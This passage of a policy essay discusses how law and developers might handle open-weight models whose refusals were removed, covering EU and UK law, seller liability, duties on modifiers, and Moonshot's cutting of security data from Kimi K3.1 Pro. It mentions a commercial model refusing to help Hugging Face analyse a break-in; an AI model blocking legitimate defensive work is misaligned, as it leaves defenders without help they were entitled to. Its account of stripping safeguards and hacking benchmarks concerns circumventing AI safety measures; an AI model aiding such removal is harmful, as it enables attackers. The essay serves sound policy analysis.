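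Such a ban would leave most uncensored models unaffected, because 57% of those that 10a Labs counted derive from Western models and 38% from Chinese ones. It could also deprive defenders of a useful tool. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company analysed a July break-in by AI agents largely with AI of its own. The company turned to a Chinese open-weight model after a commercial model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). The incident is a strong argument for keeping open weights available but a weaker one for removing refusals, since it doesn't show that Hugging Face needed an altered model.

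### Current law in the EU and the UK

The EU's AI Act (2024) imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots. Providers of the most powerful models have to assess and reduce serious risks even if they publish the weights. Providers of other open-source models have lighter duties.

Someone who only removes a model's refusals will rarely count as a provider. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a person who alters a model generally becomes its new provider only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If cost is a rough guide to computing power, a $1,200 alteration would exceed that threshold only for a model that cost less than $3,600 to train.

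The Act also puts no duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. A company that sells an ordinary chatbot built on an altered model has some duties, mainly about transparency, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires hosts to let people report illegal content, but it doesn't make a text model illegal merely because the model lacks refusals.

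The UK has no general AI act, so prosecutors would have to rely on criminal laws on particular harms. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. An uploader who advertises a model for breaking into company networks is therefore much more likely to be prosecuted than one who offers the same file for writing fiction. The new offence in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 is narrower, as it covers models adapted to generate child sexual abuse images.

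The main advantage of laws based on purpose is that they leave most legitimate users alone. Penetration testers may still worry, because people can use the same program for an authorised test or an illegal break-in. It is also difficult to prove what an anonymous uploader believed, and prosecutors may be unable to reach one who lives abroad.

### Making sellers liable

Civil liability would give sellers a financial reason to check their customers. The EU has moved in this direction with its revised Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies a product and then sells it can be liable as if it were the manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so it could apply to a business like Abliteration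 but not to a hobbyist who gives models away.

A victim would still have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage. A model sold for its lack of refusals may not count as defective when it answers a harmful request. The victim of a phishing email will also rarely know which model wrote it. The best-documented cases would probably involve sellers whose records survived, which gives sellers an incentive not to keep records.

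Lawmakers could reverse that incentive by protecting sellers who verify customers, keep secure logs and close accounts after misuse. Open sellers would then operate more like the vetted schemes that OpenAI and Anthropic run. Honest customers would face higher prices, less privacy and some wrongful rejections. A seller afraid of lawsuits might also restore so many refusals that security researchers had no reason to buy the service.

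Liability can't do much about free downloads. If it became too strict, some customers would switch from sellers who can at least see misuse to models they run at home.

### Duties on people who alter models

Governments could also require anyone who publishes an altered model to test it, describe what it will do and keep a few refusals, such as those about child abuse and biological weapons. Abliteration voluntarily keeps two limits, so a seller can evidently remove most refusals without removing all of them.

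Defining who should have this duty is hard. If it applied to anyone whose changes weaken refusals, it would cover many ordinary businesses, since even retraining on harmless material can weaken them, as Hossain and colleagues found. Uploaders could avoid a duty limited to people who intend to remove refusals by calling their work a role-play model and denying that intention.

A threshold based on audience size might be fairer. Most people who publish altered models have published only one, and making each of them pay for specialist tests would be out of proportion to the risk. Requiring tests from only the 20 largest accounts in Sokhansanj's data would have covered most downloads. Those accounts could stay below the threshold by dividing their models among new accounts, though they would lose some of their followers.

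Enforcement would remain difficult because Hugging Face accounts don't have to reveal their owners. Volunteers who adapt models to small languages could face paperwork for a problem they didn't create. Those who already publish careful descriptions would probably be the most willing to comply.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

All these measures are meant to control a model that can already do harm. A developer can also make a model less capable of harm before publishing its weights, so that removing its safeguards is less dangerous.

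Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. The company had not set out to train a hacking model. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the model's growing skill at attacks to security material in a broad dataset used midway through training and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. For the open-weight release, the company removed both and kept the general programming material.

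Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the source code and a short hint, and it had three attempts to make the software run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
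| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, so the rest of the new training added far more hacking ability than the cuts removed. An attacker hindered by the cuts could also download DeepSeek's model instead.

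This was a test of filtering late in training. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* confirms, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about security during pretraining. A developer who filtered the pretraining data as well might achieve more. But filtering probably has a limit, because finding a flaw takes many of the same skills as understanding ordinary code.

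Biology may be better suited to filtering, because a programming assistant has little need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous. But OpenAI's partial cuts to the biology data for gpt-oss suggest that the removal has to be thorough.

Legitimate users lose the same abilities as attackers do. A team checking whether a flaw in its own software is serious might find Kimi K3.1 Pro slightly less helpful because of the cuts. Moonshot acknowledges that open models help defenders, for example by checking old code that rarely gets a security review. It justifies publishing the weights partly by saying that the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

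Developers can also leave time for testing between offering a model on their own servers and publishing its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American evaluation of the model's hacking skills during that period. Moonshot could still have postponed the release if the results had alarmed it. Eleven days is a short time for a thorough evaluation, but a longer wait would delay users who need to run a model on their own computers to protect medical records or other private data.

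The same interval would let a developer give different models to different users. Moonshot had trained a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts. A company in that position could publish only the filtered model and keep the stronger one on its own servers for vetted security teams. That would confine some of the hacking ability to specialists, at least until a competitor published a model with the same ability. Security teams that can't send their code to an outside company would have to use the filtered version.
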